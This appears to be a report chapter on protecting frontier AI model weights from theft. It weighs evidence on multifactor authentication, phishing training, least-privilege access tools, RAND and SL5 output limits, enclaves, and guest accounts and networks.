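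The figures are the shares of challenges that the attacker did not pass, with the margin of error given where it is above three percentage points. Prompts did better than text messages against both phishing and targeted attacks. Doerfler and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt shows the device and location of whoever is logging in, while a text message contains only the code. Some text-message codes also stayed valid for hours, and attackers may have taken over some phone numbers.

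These rates probably overstate the protection somewhat, because an attacker who skipped a challenge to try another one counts as stopped. Phishers skipped 38 per cent of text-message challenges and 45 per cent of prompts. The perfect score for hardware keys rests on very little data, as its margin of error of 28 points suggests about a dozen phishing attempts. The design of the login is a better reason to trust the keys, because it gives a fake page nothing to pass on to the real site.

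Microsoft's data cover accounts that organisations issue to their staff, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied these accounts from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and found 1,525 compromised accounts with multifactor authentication and 15,195 without it. The researchers then used a method from epidemiology to estimate that, across the whole population, 0.0079 per cent of accounts with a second factor were compromised, compared with 1.0071 per cent of those without one, a reduction in risk of 99.22 per cent.

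Meyer and colleagues also report that over 99.99 per cent of accounts with a second factor stayed secure during those five months, but so did almost 99 per cent of accounts without one. The 99.99 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects how few accounts were compromised at all, with or without a second factor.

A smaller, more informative sample covers 7,861 accounts that had a second factor and a leaked password that an attacker had demonstrably tried. The second factor stopped 98.56 per cent of these attacks. It failed for 1.66 per cent of the accounts with text messages, 0.99 per cent of those with app codes and 0.97 per cent of those with app notifications. The study has no result for hardware keys.

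All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login system and makes the app. They did not assign second factors at random. An organisation that requires one probably has better security in other ways, which may account for some of the 99.22 per cent. This is less of a problem for the leaked-password sample, because an attacker had the right password in every case. Both companies' results indicate that nearly any second factor stops the great majority of ordinary attacks that use stolen passwords.

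### When the attacker wants one laboratory

Most of the attacks in both studies were mass attacks. Only 453 of the challenges that Doerfler and colleagues analysed, or about one in 775, came from targeted attacks, and these involved 214 accounts. A bot that fails moves on to the next account on its list, whereas someone who wants a particular model's weights has only a few hundred useful accounts to choose from and will keep trying.

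Repeated attempts greatly improve an attacker's chances. Successful targeted attackers faced between one and nine challenges before getting in. If an attacker passes a text-message challenge 24 per cent of the time and makes five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75 per cent. For push prompts, at 10 per cent per attempt, it is 41 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since an employee who has noticed one attack will be more careful with the next, but the rates per challenge clearly understate the risk to someone an attacker has singled out.

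Even these attackers were probably weaker than the ones who worry AI developers most. Doerfler and colleagues took the 214 accounts from earlier research on hackers for hire, whose budgets are far below the $10 million of an OC4 operation. The only measurement of targeted attacks on hardware keys covers two attempts, far too few to estimate a rate.

A determined attacker will also look for the weakest login the company still accepts. If an employee has a hardware key but can log in with a texted code when she leaves the key at home, an attacker can use a fake login page to tell her the key isn't working and ask for the code. Her account is then about as safe as one protected only by texted codes. The company has to remove the weaker options for important accounts.

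### Can training do the same job?

Employees would not need a phishing-resistant login if they recognised every fake page. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, tested how close training brings them to that. The researchers presented it in May 2025, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

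The trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, who received simulated phishing messages over eight months in 2023. The organisation assigned them at random to five groups. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on a link saw a training page with either a fixed text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the untrained one. The choice of message made a much bigger difference. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but almost 31 per cent clicked on a message about a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once. How recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

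One reason may be that few people read the training. Over half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of all sessions. Those who had finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click on a phishing link later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Suppose that a phishing message reaches 20 members of a research team and each has a 10 per cent chance of clicking, which was about the median in the trial. The attacker may need only one of them to click. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one does is 88 per cent. With training, each person's chance is 8.3 per cent, and the probability that at least one clicks is still 82 per cent.

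The trial took place at a single organisation and measured clicks, not whether people went on to enter their passwords. It also did not test whether trained employees report suspicious messages sooner, which could help a security team warn everyone else. But Ho and colleagues found nothing to suggest that training could replace a technical control. They recommend spending on hardware keys and on password managers that fill in passwords only on the right site. Nevo and colleagues include both technical controls and training in the RAND benchmark for SL2, with regular security training and phishing drills.

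### Stolen sessions and help-desk resets

A FIDO login prevents an attacker from obtaining a session through a relay, because the relayed login fails. It does not stop malicious software on the employee's laptop from copying the session token after she logs in. Neither the Google nor the Microsoft study reports such thefts separately. The Microsoft study reviewed only accounts with suspicious activity, so it could have missed stolen sessions that were used without raising suspicion.

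The company can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner. At NIST's highest level, users must log in again at least every 12 hours, and NIST recommends ending a session after 15 minutes without activity. The company can also tie the session to a cryptographic key in the laptop's hardware, so that a copied token doesn't work on another machine. If the attacker controls the laptop, neither measure is enough, because malicious software can act from the laptop while the employee is logged in.

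The other remaining route is through the help desk. An attacker calls, claims to be a researcher who has lost her hardware key, and asks for a new login. If the help desk agrees, the strength of the old key doesn't matter. The attacker may sound convincing after collecting the researcher's job title, telephone number and manager's name from public profiles or an earlier phishing message.

Google's figures suggest that such details are weak proof of identity. Asking for the phone number on file stopped only 26 per cent of phishers, and asking for the last login location stopped 10 per cent. Google's questions were automated, but a help desk that relies on similar facts has the same problem. It is safer to require the employee to appear in person, or to have a colleague who knows her confirm the request over a separate channel.

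The company can also make resets rare by giving everyone two hardware keys at the start, one to be kept somewhere safe. Printed backup codes are a poor substitute. When Doerfler and colleagues studied people trying to recover a Google account, only 7 per cent (±6 points) of the requests for a printed code succeeded.

Adding a new key needs the same care as replacing a lost one. If an employee can register a key after logging in with only a password, a thief who has the password can register their own key and keep access after the employee changes the password. The system should require an existing hardware key before it registers a new one. After any reset by the help desk, the system should withhold access to the weights until the security team has confirmed the change with the employee.

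### RAND's rules and the cost of asking again

RAND accepts text messages and app codes for sensitive access at SL1. Evidence from Google and Microsoft suggests that these already stop most attackers who work through lists of stolen passwords. At SL2, RAND requires FIDO authentication or hardware keys for "sensitive interactions", which matters most against attackers who target a particular employee.

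The term covers opening the weight files, working with code that can access the weights, and working with any code or settings that affect the system's security. Employees have to use the key either for every such interaction or only when a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. RAND's example is much stricter than NIST's highest level, where a researcher who works without long breaks might log in once or twice a day.

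Asking for the key again every minute helps mainly against stolen sessions. A thief with a copied token has at most a minute before the system asks for a key they don't have. That may be enough time to start a large download, so the system also has to control transfers that are already running.

The burden on a researcher depends on how much of her day counts as sensitive. If she has to touch her key 100 times a day and each touch takes five seconds, she loses about eight minutes, plus any loss of concentration from the interruptions. The touch itself seems easy. In Google's data, practically everyone who tried to use a hardware key succeeded, but people had it with them for only 67 per cent of logins. Phones have the same drawback. Google (2019) reported an experiment in which 38 per cent of users did not have access to their phones when challenged. A key that stays in the laptop avoids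 the problem, but a thief who takes the laptop then has the key too and needs only the password or PIN.

Frequent requests can also weaken the control. Someone who touches a key 100 times a day stops thinking about why, and most keys have no screen to show what they are signing. Malicious software on the user's laptop could make its own request when the user expects one. Repeated push prompts create a similar problem, but here the attacker first has to get into the laptop.

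A company can keep the 60-second rule tolerable by applying it to fewer actions. If it separates code that can read the weights from its other research code, most researchers will seldom trigger a request, and those who do will have more reason to notice an unexpected one. Long training jobs can't wait for someone to touch a key, so they need machine credentials with their own limits. For ordinary email and documents, one FIDO login a day is probably a better compromise than a request every minute, which would give employees a strong motive to get around it.

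## How do access management tools keep permissions to a minimum?

After an engineer logs in with her hardware key, the company's systems still check, every time she tries to open something, that she is allowed to. Access management tools are the software a company uses to set the rules for these checks, review which accounts can reach what, and remove permissions that nobody needs any more.

### One request for a weights file

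Suppose the engineer wants to load a file of weights to continue fine-tuning a model, and the company stores it with a cloud provider. She starts at the single sign-on page. The sign-on service checks her password and key, then gives her browser a signed statement of who she is and which groups she belongs to. The cloud system accepts that signature, so she doesn't need a separate password for it.

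Next she picks a role, which is a named set of permissions such as "fine-tuning, model A". The cloud system checks that one of her groups may use the role and issues a temporary credential that expires after, say, an hour.

Her program sends this credential to the storage system with a request to read the file. The storage system checks the request against the role's permissions and against the resource policy, a set of rules attached to the storage itself. For example, the role might let her read any file of model A, while the resource policy blocks requests from outside the internal network. Cloud systems generally refuse a request unless a rule allows it, and a rule that denies a request overrides any rule that allows it. The company can therefore put one rule on the weights storage that blocks everyone outside a short list, whatever other permissions they have.

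Encryption adds another permission check. In RAND's SL2 benchmark, the company encrypts stored weights and keeps the decryption keys in a separate key management system, which has its own permissions. An administrator who can read every file in storage but can't use the keys gets only scrambled data.

Finally, the system logs the account, role, file, time and result of each request. At SL2, new entries can be added to the log but nobody can edit old ones, so a thief who takes over the engineer's account can't erase the traces. The system should log refused requests too. If an account requests five models it has never used before, someone should call its owner.

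### Roles, attributes and inherited rights

Roles work well when there are few of them. At SL1 a company needs only a handful, but least privilege requires finer distinctions. With five models, four kinds of task and five environments, a company needs 100 roles to have one for every combination. Administrators choosing from such a long list tend to give people a broader role that certainly covers the job.

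Attribute-based permissions avoid the long list by using labels. The company labels accounts, devices and files, and the system compares the labels when a request arrives. One rule might let an employee start jobs on any model with the same project label as her account, if her laptop has current security updates. If she changes projects, an administrator changes her label, which also changes her permissions. One drawback is that anyone who can edit labels can grant access. It is also harder to work out who can open a given file, because that depends on the current labels of every account.

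Many companies combine the two methods, for example by using roles to divide work broadly and labels to identify individual projects. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes restrictions based on both roles and privileges, and a central inventory of models in production. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also applies roles to training, so only authorised users can start or change a training run.

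Inheritance makes either method easier to run, but it also makes mistakes more likely. A permission on a folder usually applies to everything inside it, and a group can contain other groups. If a training job saves new weights in a general research folder, every researcher with access to that folder can read them immediately, although nobody decided that they should.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a similar problem in a small task-management program. The program consists of five functions, separate pieces of code that the cloud provider runs on demand, and all five inherit one policy with six permissions. Each function needs only one of the six. The function that lists tasks can also delete them, so an attacker who takes over that function can destroy the records. Giving each function its own policy would remove five of its six permissions without affecting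 the program.

### What an account can really do

A list of an account's direct permissions can greatly understate what the account can access. For example, an intern's account might be unable to read any weights but able to start jobs on the computing cluster and choose the role each job runs under. If one of the available roles belongs to the backup system, which can read all storage, the intern can start a job under that role and have it copy the weights.

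A permission tool finds such routes by collecting the policies and mapping accounts, roles and resources. It starts from one account, adds every role the account can take on or hand to a program, then repeats this for each added role until it finds no new ones. If R(a) is the set of roles account a can reach this way, and P(r) is what role r may do after explicit refusals, the account's real permissions are its own plus the union of P(r) over every r in R(a). In the example, R(a) contains the backup role, so the intern's real permissions include reading the weights.

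The tool also has to include the power to change permissions when it assesses what an account can do. An account that can edit its own policy can give itself any other permission, however few it has now.

Some routes to the weights don't appear in any policy. If an intern can edit a script that a privileged job runs every night, they can add a line that copies the weights. A tool that checks only policies will miss this. RAND's rules for sensitive interactions help because they also cover work on code that can access the weights.

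After a tool identifies what an account can do, it has to determine what the account should be able to do. Commercial tools often check the logs and flag permissions that an account hasn't used for some months. This is simple, but the logs show only past use. A recovery team may need a permission only once a year, in an emergency, and a careless cleanup would remove it. An account may also regularly use access that it never needed.

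### How large is the excess?

Yeboah-Duako and Datta built PrivLess, a tool that analyzes a program's code to identify permissions it doesn't need. PrivLess finds every call a function makes to a cloud service, looks up the permissions each call requires, and subtracts these from the permissions the developer granted. They applied it to 789 open-source applications, containing 1,293 functions, written for AWS Lambda, Amazon's cloud service for running such functions.

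They found excess permissions in 47.7 per cent of the applications. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions but needed only 1.55. In 18.8 per cent of the applications, an attacker could use some of the unneeded permissions to gain wider access, for example by taking on another role. Twelve applications had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection.

Much of the excess permission comes from wildcards, which grant everything that matches a pattern. A developer who writes "s3:*" grants all 106 actions in Amazon's file storage service, when the program may only need to read files. Wildcards save time at first because the program never fails for lack of a permission. Policies shared by several functions also grant more than each one needs. The overprivilege ratio, which compares granted with needed permissions, was 3.6 for policies written for a single function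 and 95.9 for policies that covered all of an application's functions.

The average of 418.75 excess permissions is a poor guide to a typical application, because more than half had none and a single wildcard can add hundreds. The applications were also public projects on GitHub, whose developers may have been less careful than a company with a security team, but such a company has many more accounts and older policies to manage. PrivLess can miss some calls when it analyzes code, and would then count a necessary permission as excess. The study covers programs, so it doesn't measure the excess permissions of employees.

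Many of the other published figures on unused cloud permissions come from companies that sell tools for removing them. A vendor can usually measure only its own customers and benefits if the result looks alarming, so these figures are weak evidence about companies in general. Yeboah-Duako and Datta also repeat an estimate that roughly 82 per cent of enterprises have had security problems from misconfigured policies, but they took it from other publications and did not measure it themselves.

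Permissions can grow even if a company changes nothing, because cloud providers sometimes update the ready-made policies they offer for common jobs. In December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a policy for its support service, which was supposed to have access only to metadata (information about the files, not their contents). A company that relies on such policies for its weights storage needs an alert whenever one of them changes. The separate permission on the decryption key also helps, because a provider's mistake in one policy is less likely to give access to both the files and the key.

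### When people join, move and leave

A new employee's access should start from the personnel record. When the company registers her as a research engineer, the tool gives her the basic role for that job. If she needs more access, she files a request that names the resource, the reason and an end date, and the resource's owner decides. Her manager knows what she is working on, but the owner is more likely to know what the permission would let her do.

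Moves between teams cause the most lasting excess permissions. When an employee changes teams, her new team asks for the permissions she needs and notices at once if one is missing, but nobody notices the old ones. After three moves, with ten permissions from each of four teams, she has 40 and uses perhaps ten. A thief who steals her login gets all 40. The tool can prevent this buildup by removing the old team's permissions automatically when her personnel record changes, with a week or two of overlap if she has work to hand over.

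When an employee leaves, the company disables her single sign-on account, which removes most of her access at once. It also has to end her open sessions, close any logins outside the central directory, and replace shared secrets she knew and any machine credentials she created for her programs. The same procedure must work within minutes if the company suspects a theft. RAND's SL1 already includes tools for quickly removing compromised accounts and devices.

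Periodic reviews are supposed to catch whatever these routines miss. Every few months the tool sends someone a list of permissions to confirm or remove. Suppose a manager has 12 employees with 25 permissions each. Checking all 300 entries at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and many have names she doesn't understand. She has an incentive to approve everything, because that takes a minute and nobody complains, while an employee who loses a permission by mistake can't work the next morning and will blame her.

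In reviews of this kind, reviewers very likely approve many permissions without properly checking them, which security staff call rubber-stamping. There are few good independent measurements of how common this is, and companies that sell review software have an incentive to report a high figure. A company can measure the problem itself by adding a few plainly wrong permissions to the lists, on test accounts that can't reach anything, and counting how many the reviewers remove.

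Shorter lists help reviewers, as does showing when each person last used a permission. Letting permissions expire is more effective, because an inattentive reviewer can leave a permission in place, while an expiring one lapses unless somebody asks for it again and remembers why she needs it. At SL3, RAND rules out persistent access to the weights and requires users to renew their permissions periodically. It also calls for software to enforce security policies wherever feasible at that level, so that nobody has to remember to act on an expiry date.

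### Access for a few hours

With just-in-time access, an engineer has no permission to use the weights until she requests it for a particular task. She gives a reason and a duration, and a colleague or an automatic rule approves the request. The tool then adds her to the role that grants the permission and removes her when the time is up. It should end her sessions at the same moment, and the company has to decide what happens to jobs that are still running.

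The difference between standing and temporary access can be measured in account-hours, the number of accounts with access multiplied by the hours each has it. A month has about 730 hours, so if 200 people have standing access, the exposure is 200 × 730 = 146,000 account-hours a month. If 20 people each receive five four-hour grants a month, it is 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 account-hours, or 365 times less. Cutting the number of people accounts for a factor of 10, and cutting the hours per person accounts for a factor of 36.5.

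The risk of theft falls by less than a factor of 365, because attackers can wait for a grant. A thief who steals the login of one of the 20 people and tries it once, at a random time, has a 2.7 per cent chance of finding a grant active. But a thief who controls that person's laptop for the whole month will be present for all five grants, and even an OC2 attacker has time to wait for one. If the tool approves requests automatically, the thief can get a grant immediately by typing in a plausible reason.

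Four hours is also more than enough time to copy a model. At ten gigabits a second, a fast but ordinary connection within a data centre, a program can copy a one-terabyte (TB) model in about 13 minutes. The fall in exposure would matter much more if the holder could not copy the entire model in an hour.

Each short grant also leaves a record of who requested access and why, which makes unusual requests easier to spot. The company still needs emergency ("break glass") access in case the approval system fails, and any use of it should raise an alarm.

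### Using the weights without reading them

At RAND's SL3, even an authorised user can no longer read the weight files directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. The engineer's request at the start of this section would therefore fail. She would have to use the model through software that makes the weights hard to take out. RAND proposes three kinds of interface for this and lets the security team reject some or add others.

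The first lets users call only functions that the security team has examined. Customers send text and get text back. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers can use two functions. One accepts input vectors (the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model) and returns the final layer's output. The other accepts gradients for the final layer (numbers that show how its output should change) and returns the matching gradients for the inputs.

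These functions are hard to examine because one that looks harmless can still expose the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, for instance, a program can call it for every weight. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own loss function (the formula that scores a model's output during training) and see the resulting score. An engineer could define the loss as the value of one weight, and the score would then reveal it.

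The second kind of interface lets researchers run any code they like on a secured server but strictly limits how much data comes out. The limit is on the number of bytes, regardless of what the output appears to contain, because a researcher could hide weights in a chart or a table of results.

The third is an isolated room where engineers can do anything with the weights, including producing unlimited output, on machines with no network connection and no working external ports. Guards or technical checks ensure that no storage device enters or leaves. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work but expensive and hard to scale.

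RAND also limits how many people may have the riskier kinds of access.

| Kind of access | Main restriction | Most people allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | The functions themselves make copying difficult | No number; the more flexible ones only for people with a concrete need |
| Any code, limited output | Cap on the data that leaves the server | 100 |
| Isolated room | No network, no storage devices in or out | 50 |
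| Making copies of the weights | Approval for each copy by several people, including a senior executive | 20 |

If the last three groups don't overlap, up to 170 people have at least one of these kinds of access. Nevo and colleagues report that some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights impossible to secure unless the number of authorised people fell to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo and colleagues argue that better interfaces ease the conflict, because a person who can't extract the weights adds less risk. That applies to people who can call only approved functions, but not to the 20 who can make copies, so that group is the best place to start cutting.

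### Do RAND's output limits add up?

For the second interface, RAND suggests, as an example, limiting total output per year to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It mentions a server that releases 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour, and a monthly quota of one gigabyte (GB) for each approved researcher. It also suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, for example 50, although elsewhere in the benchmark it allows 100 people this kind of access.

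The table gives these figures for a 1 TB model, a size that RAND says some frontier models had reached by 2024. The last column assumes that a thief needs only a tenth of that.

| Limit | Output per year | Share of 1 TB | Share of 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| One researcher at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
| 50 researchers at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | All of it in two months |
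| 100 researchers at 1 GB a month | 1,200 GB | All of it in ten months | All of it in one month |

One server releasing data at the hourly limit stays well within the 1 per cent limit, though three would slightly exceed it. A single researcher using the full monthly quota would also exceed it. The two figures are inconsistent too, since a server that releases 400 KB an hour can deliver only about 290 megabytes (MB) in a month, less than a third of one person's quota. RAND puts the hourly limit at about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is 889 bits, or 111 bytes, per second. Most likely, somebody confused bits with bytes.

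The quotas are safe only if a cap on the total across all accounts also applies. For a 1 TB model, a cap of 1 per cent a year allows 10 GB. Divided among 50 accounts, that leaves each researcher about 17 MB a month, a sixtieth of the suggested quota. A company that adopts RAND's examples has to decide which of the two limits it intends to apply.

The last column of the table follows RAND's recommendation to assume that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than its actual size. One reason is that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, so if the original uses 16, a thief can leave three-quarters of the data behind. Another is that many models consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that even 25 per cent of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would shrink 1 TB to about 63 GB.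 On RAND's assumption, even the single server at 400 KB an hour exceeds 1 per cent.

The quotas still protect against a single dishonest researcher, who at 1 GB a month would need more than eight years to take out 100 GB, by which time the model would be obsolete. They fail against an attacker who controls dozens of accounts or breaks into the software that counts the bytes. For SL4, RAND calls for a limit on all connections combined, enforced by hardware such as low-bandwidth cables, and gives 5 per cent a year as an example.

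Output limits also make short grants far more useful. During a four-hour grant, a thief with direct read access can copy the entire 1 TB model many times, while a thief restricted to the interface, at 400 KB per hour, can take only 1.6 MB.

### A second person's approval

The controls described so far depend on the software that enforces them. An engineer who can change the restricted interface's code can remove the restriction, so at SL3 at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND requires that nobody be able to bypass this rule by using a command that forces a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting a known flaw. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they go ahead.

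The benefit depends on how many people can approve changes. Suppose each authorised account independently has a 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control at some point, and any two accounts together can approve a change.

| People who can approve | At least one account compromised | At least two accounts compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

A two-person rule cuts the attacker's chance by a factor of ten in the small group, but by less than a factor of three in the larger one. A real attacker's chance is probably higher than these figures, because one phishing message may catch several members of a team, and colleagues who trust each other may approve changes without reading them, much as managers do with access reviews.

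At SL4, RAND calls for at least 24 hours to pass between when a change to the interface code is proposed and when it is approved. Without this delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could propose and approve a change in one night. The delay gives those employees a working day to notice the change.

### What researchers lose

Researchers have a serious objection to restricted interfaces. When they investigate why a training run failed, or what a group of artificial neurons does, they often don't know in advance what they need to look at. They examine some numbers, form a guess and immediately look at others. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including those that use popular debugging and interpretability software, fit none of its three alternatives.

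The 400 KB output limit is tight for interpretability researchers, who often study activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, 400 KB holds that layer's activations for 20 tokens, or about 15 words. Researchers who normally save activations for millions of words and study them on another machine can't do so under this limit.

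A researcher can run the analysis on the secured server and take out only the result. A chart or a table of averages may need only a few hundred kilobytes, even if the program behind it processed terabytes of activations. RAND expects that developers may have to build additional software to help researchers use their quota efficiently. Researchers can use the isolated room for work that needs free exploration. They can also try out many methods on small models that need less protection, which is why RAND's benchmarks focus on research with large trained models.

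These replies don't settle the matter, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a researcher has to travel to the isolated room and leave her usual devices outside. Nevo and colleagues report a heated debate among their experts about output limits. Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought they would have little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Who is right depends largely on how much research needs bulky output from the largest models. A developer could find out by recording how much data its researchers take out over a few months, then checking how much of their analysis of that data could have run on the server.

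Until a developer has such figures, it seems reasonable to restrict copying whole files first. Few researchers need their own copy of a frontier model, so this hinders few of them. The developer can set the output limit higher at first and lower it as the tools improve.

### Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* favours security much more strongly in this conflict. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare and leaves many ordinary access controls to existing government standards.

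The draft puts the most sensitive models in weight enclaves. An enclave is a separate network inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Every system that needs direct access to the weights must run in an enclave, including those for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Other research happens in the larger network, where researchers can send requests to the models without having access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no network link to other enclaves. Staff who need to move more data out of an enclave than its connection allows have to carry it on encrypted physical media.

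| | RAND, SL3 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Changes to sensitive code; several people for each copy of the weights | Privileged actions that the company selects, especially those involving protected models or their keys |
| Who must take part | A senior executive for copies | At least one specially vetted custodian for any operation on the weights |
| Code that runs next to the weights | Any code, if output is limited or the room is isolated | Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed |
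| Output limit | Example of 1% of the weights a year, for one kind of interface | Hardware limit on everything that leaves an enclave; no figure yet |
| Interactive research on the weights | Possible within those limits | Prohibited |

The draft calls two-person approval "dual authorisation". One way to enforce it is to split a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. This is stronger than an approval button, because an attacker who breaks into the approval software still lacks the key. The NIST text the draft builds on also suggests rotating approvers, so that two of them have less opportunity to conspire.

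The custodians belong to the highest of five sensitivity levels, which determine how thoroughly the company vets and monitors each employee. According to the draft, private vetting may not be enough against the most capable states, and companies may need government help.

The ban on interactive coding affects interpretability researchers most. At SL3, a researcher can change a line of her program and rerun it immediately, but in an enclave each new version must first pass testing and be signed. If that takes two hours, she gets four attempts in an eight-hour day. She can prepare her code outside the enclave on a less sensitive model, where the draft allows more freedom, but the code may behave differently on the protected model.

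In return, signed code closes a gap in RAND's second interface, where a researcher can run any program, restricted only by the byte count. The draft warns that signed code still allows composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to extract what none of them would reveal alone. RAND's approved functions have the same problem. The draft describes two possible remedies. Built-in software on the AI chips could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could permit only larger blocks of operations that it has verified as a whole.

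Both remedies suit training and serving a model better than interpretability research, because those tasks repeat the same operations, whereas a researcher keeps inventing new ones. The draft leaves open whether such checks are feasible for interpretability work and how much data an enclave may release. It assumes that the weights are far larger than the outputs a company needs, and suggests making outputs smaller by combining results or removing a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. If a model's useful outputs approach the size of its weights, the draft requires other controls in place of the bandwidth limit.

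## What do guest accounts and shared networks expose?

An AI developer can tie employees' permissions to their personnel records, so that employees lose those permissions when they resign or change teams. It has no such records for visiting researchers, contractors or the computer in the lobby, and most companies give them guest accounts or a separate guest network. These should not provide access to the weights, but an attacker may be able to use them to reach the laptop of someone who works with the weights.

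### Three kinds of guest account

Nevo and colleagues tell companies at SL2 to disable guest accounts "whenever possible" but don't define "guest account". The term can mean a login built into a machine, a temporary account for a visitor, or an outsider's entry in the company's cloud directory, which is the cloud provider's central list of the company's accounts and groups.

| | Built-in guest login | Visitor account | Outside collaborator |
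|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Often none | Temporary password or code | Login at her own organisation |
| Usual access | Open folders on one machine | The internet, perhaps a printer | Whatever employees share with her, and parts of the directory |
| Effect of disabling it | Old scanners and shared folders may stop working | Visitors may borrow an employee's login | Joint projects stop |

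Windows has a built-in account called Guest that needs no password. Microsoft disables it by default, but some network storage devices and older file servers have a similar account enabled. A researcher might also enable one so that colleagues can open a folder without logging in. Anyone who can reach the machine over the network can then open the folder, and the log identifies them only as "guest". If the folder contains a saved copy of a model's weights, the company's password rules and hardware keys don't protect that copy.

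A company can disable nearly all guest logins without much trouble if it first checks what uses them. An old office scanner, for example, may save documents to a folder that accepts guests. Administrators can record all guest logins for a month and give any program or device that still needs access its own machine credential. If they then disable the guest account instead of deleting it, they can quickly reverse a mistake.

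Visitor accounts become dangerous when reception uses one login for everybody and never changes it, because every past visitor still knows the password. Giving each visitor a separate account that expires at the end of the day is safer. Abolishing visitor accounts can backfire, because an employee whose visitor needs to get online may type in her own password.

Outside collaborators, such as university co-authors and auditors, log in through their own organisations, which confirm their identities to the company's directory. Unless the company requires further proof, it relies on those organisations' passwords and second factors. These guests are the hardest to do without, and cutting them off interrupts real work. When Microsoft retired an older way of sharing files with outsiders in July 2025, the people affected needed someone to share the files with them again.

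Unused guest accounts accumulate quickly. Suppose a laboratory invites ten collaborators a month and each project lasts three months. After two years it has invited 240 people, of whom about 30 still need access. If nobody removes the others, 210 unneeded accounts remain. Their owners are unlikely to notice a stranger's login, and the laboratory's process for departing employees doesn't cover them. Every guest account needs an employee responsible for it and an expiry date that only that employee can extend.

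### What a guest in a cloud directory can do

In Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, a guest with no extra permissions can look up individual employees and see the members of many groups, but can't list the entire directory. This access can help an attacker choose whom to phish. By default, guests can also invite other guests. Administrators can change both settings.

*Restless Guests* (Maxwell-Stewart, 2025) describes a less obvious default, using the case of a guest account whose login details had leaked to the dark web. The account had no roles, group memberships or permissions in the host company's directory, but somebody had used it to create a subscription there. In Microsoft's cloud, a subscription is a container for machines, storage and the bill for them.

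*Restless Guests*, an article from BeyondTrust, the security company where Maxwell-Stewart works, traces this to billing roles. A guest's own organisation may have given her a role that lets her create subscriptions. That role belongs to a billing account outside both organisations' directories. By default, she can use it to create a subscription in any directory where she is a guest, and she then owns that subscription. A permission tool that examines only the host's directory would show her account as having no permissions.

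A guest who owns a new, empty subscription still needs to take further steps to gain access to the company's existing storage. The Hacker News (2025) describes one such step, in which an attacker can register devices under the subscription and make them appear to be compliant company devices. If a company rule gives every compliant laptop access to some resource, the attacker's device gets that access too. TROOPERS's *Restless Guest*, the summary of a conference talk on the research, adds that attackers can create hidden accounts for later use and that Microsoft has confirmed real attacks by this method.

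All four sources come from BeyondTrust's researchers or promote its product, and the article in The Hacker News says the full implications need more study. The evidence that guests can create subscriptions is good, but none of the sources shows an attacker getting from there to something as closely guarded as model weights.

A company can close this route with settings that Microsoft provides but leaves off by default. It should also add a rule to the weights storage that explicitly denies access to all guest accounts. Outside evaluators who need only a model's answers can use an API, as customers do.

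### How a company separates its guest network

Visitors usually connect to a wireless network called something like "Guest", while employees use one with a different name. The names by themselves don't keep the traffic separate, because one access point, the radio that links wireless devices to the wired network, can broadcast both names and send all the traffic over the same cable.

Virtual local area networks (VLANs) separate visitors' traffic from employees' traffic. The access point labels each group's traffic with a different number, and the switches, which pass data between cables, keep the two apart as if each had its own wiring. Traffic can cross from one VLAN to the other only through a router, and without firewall rules the router connects the two networks again. The company needs a rule on the router that lets visitors reach the internet but blocks anything they send to internal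 machines.

Many companies add client isolation, which stops wireless devices on the same network from communicating directly, so one visitor's infected laptop can't attack another visitor's.

At SL3, RAND requires 802.1X on wired and wireless networks. Without it, a Wi-Fi network often admits anyone who knows a shared passphrase, and the company can't revoke one person's access without changing the passphrase for everyone. With 802.1X, the access point initially blocks everything except a login exchange, which it forwards to an authentication server, and it opens the connection only if the server approves. The server can also assign the device to a VLAN, so a visitor who plugs a laptop into a meeting room socket gets the guest network or no connection.

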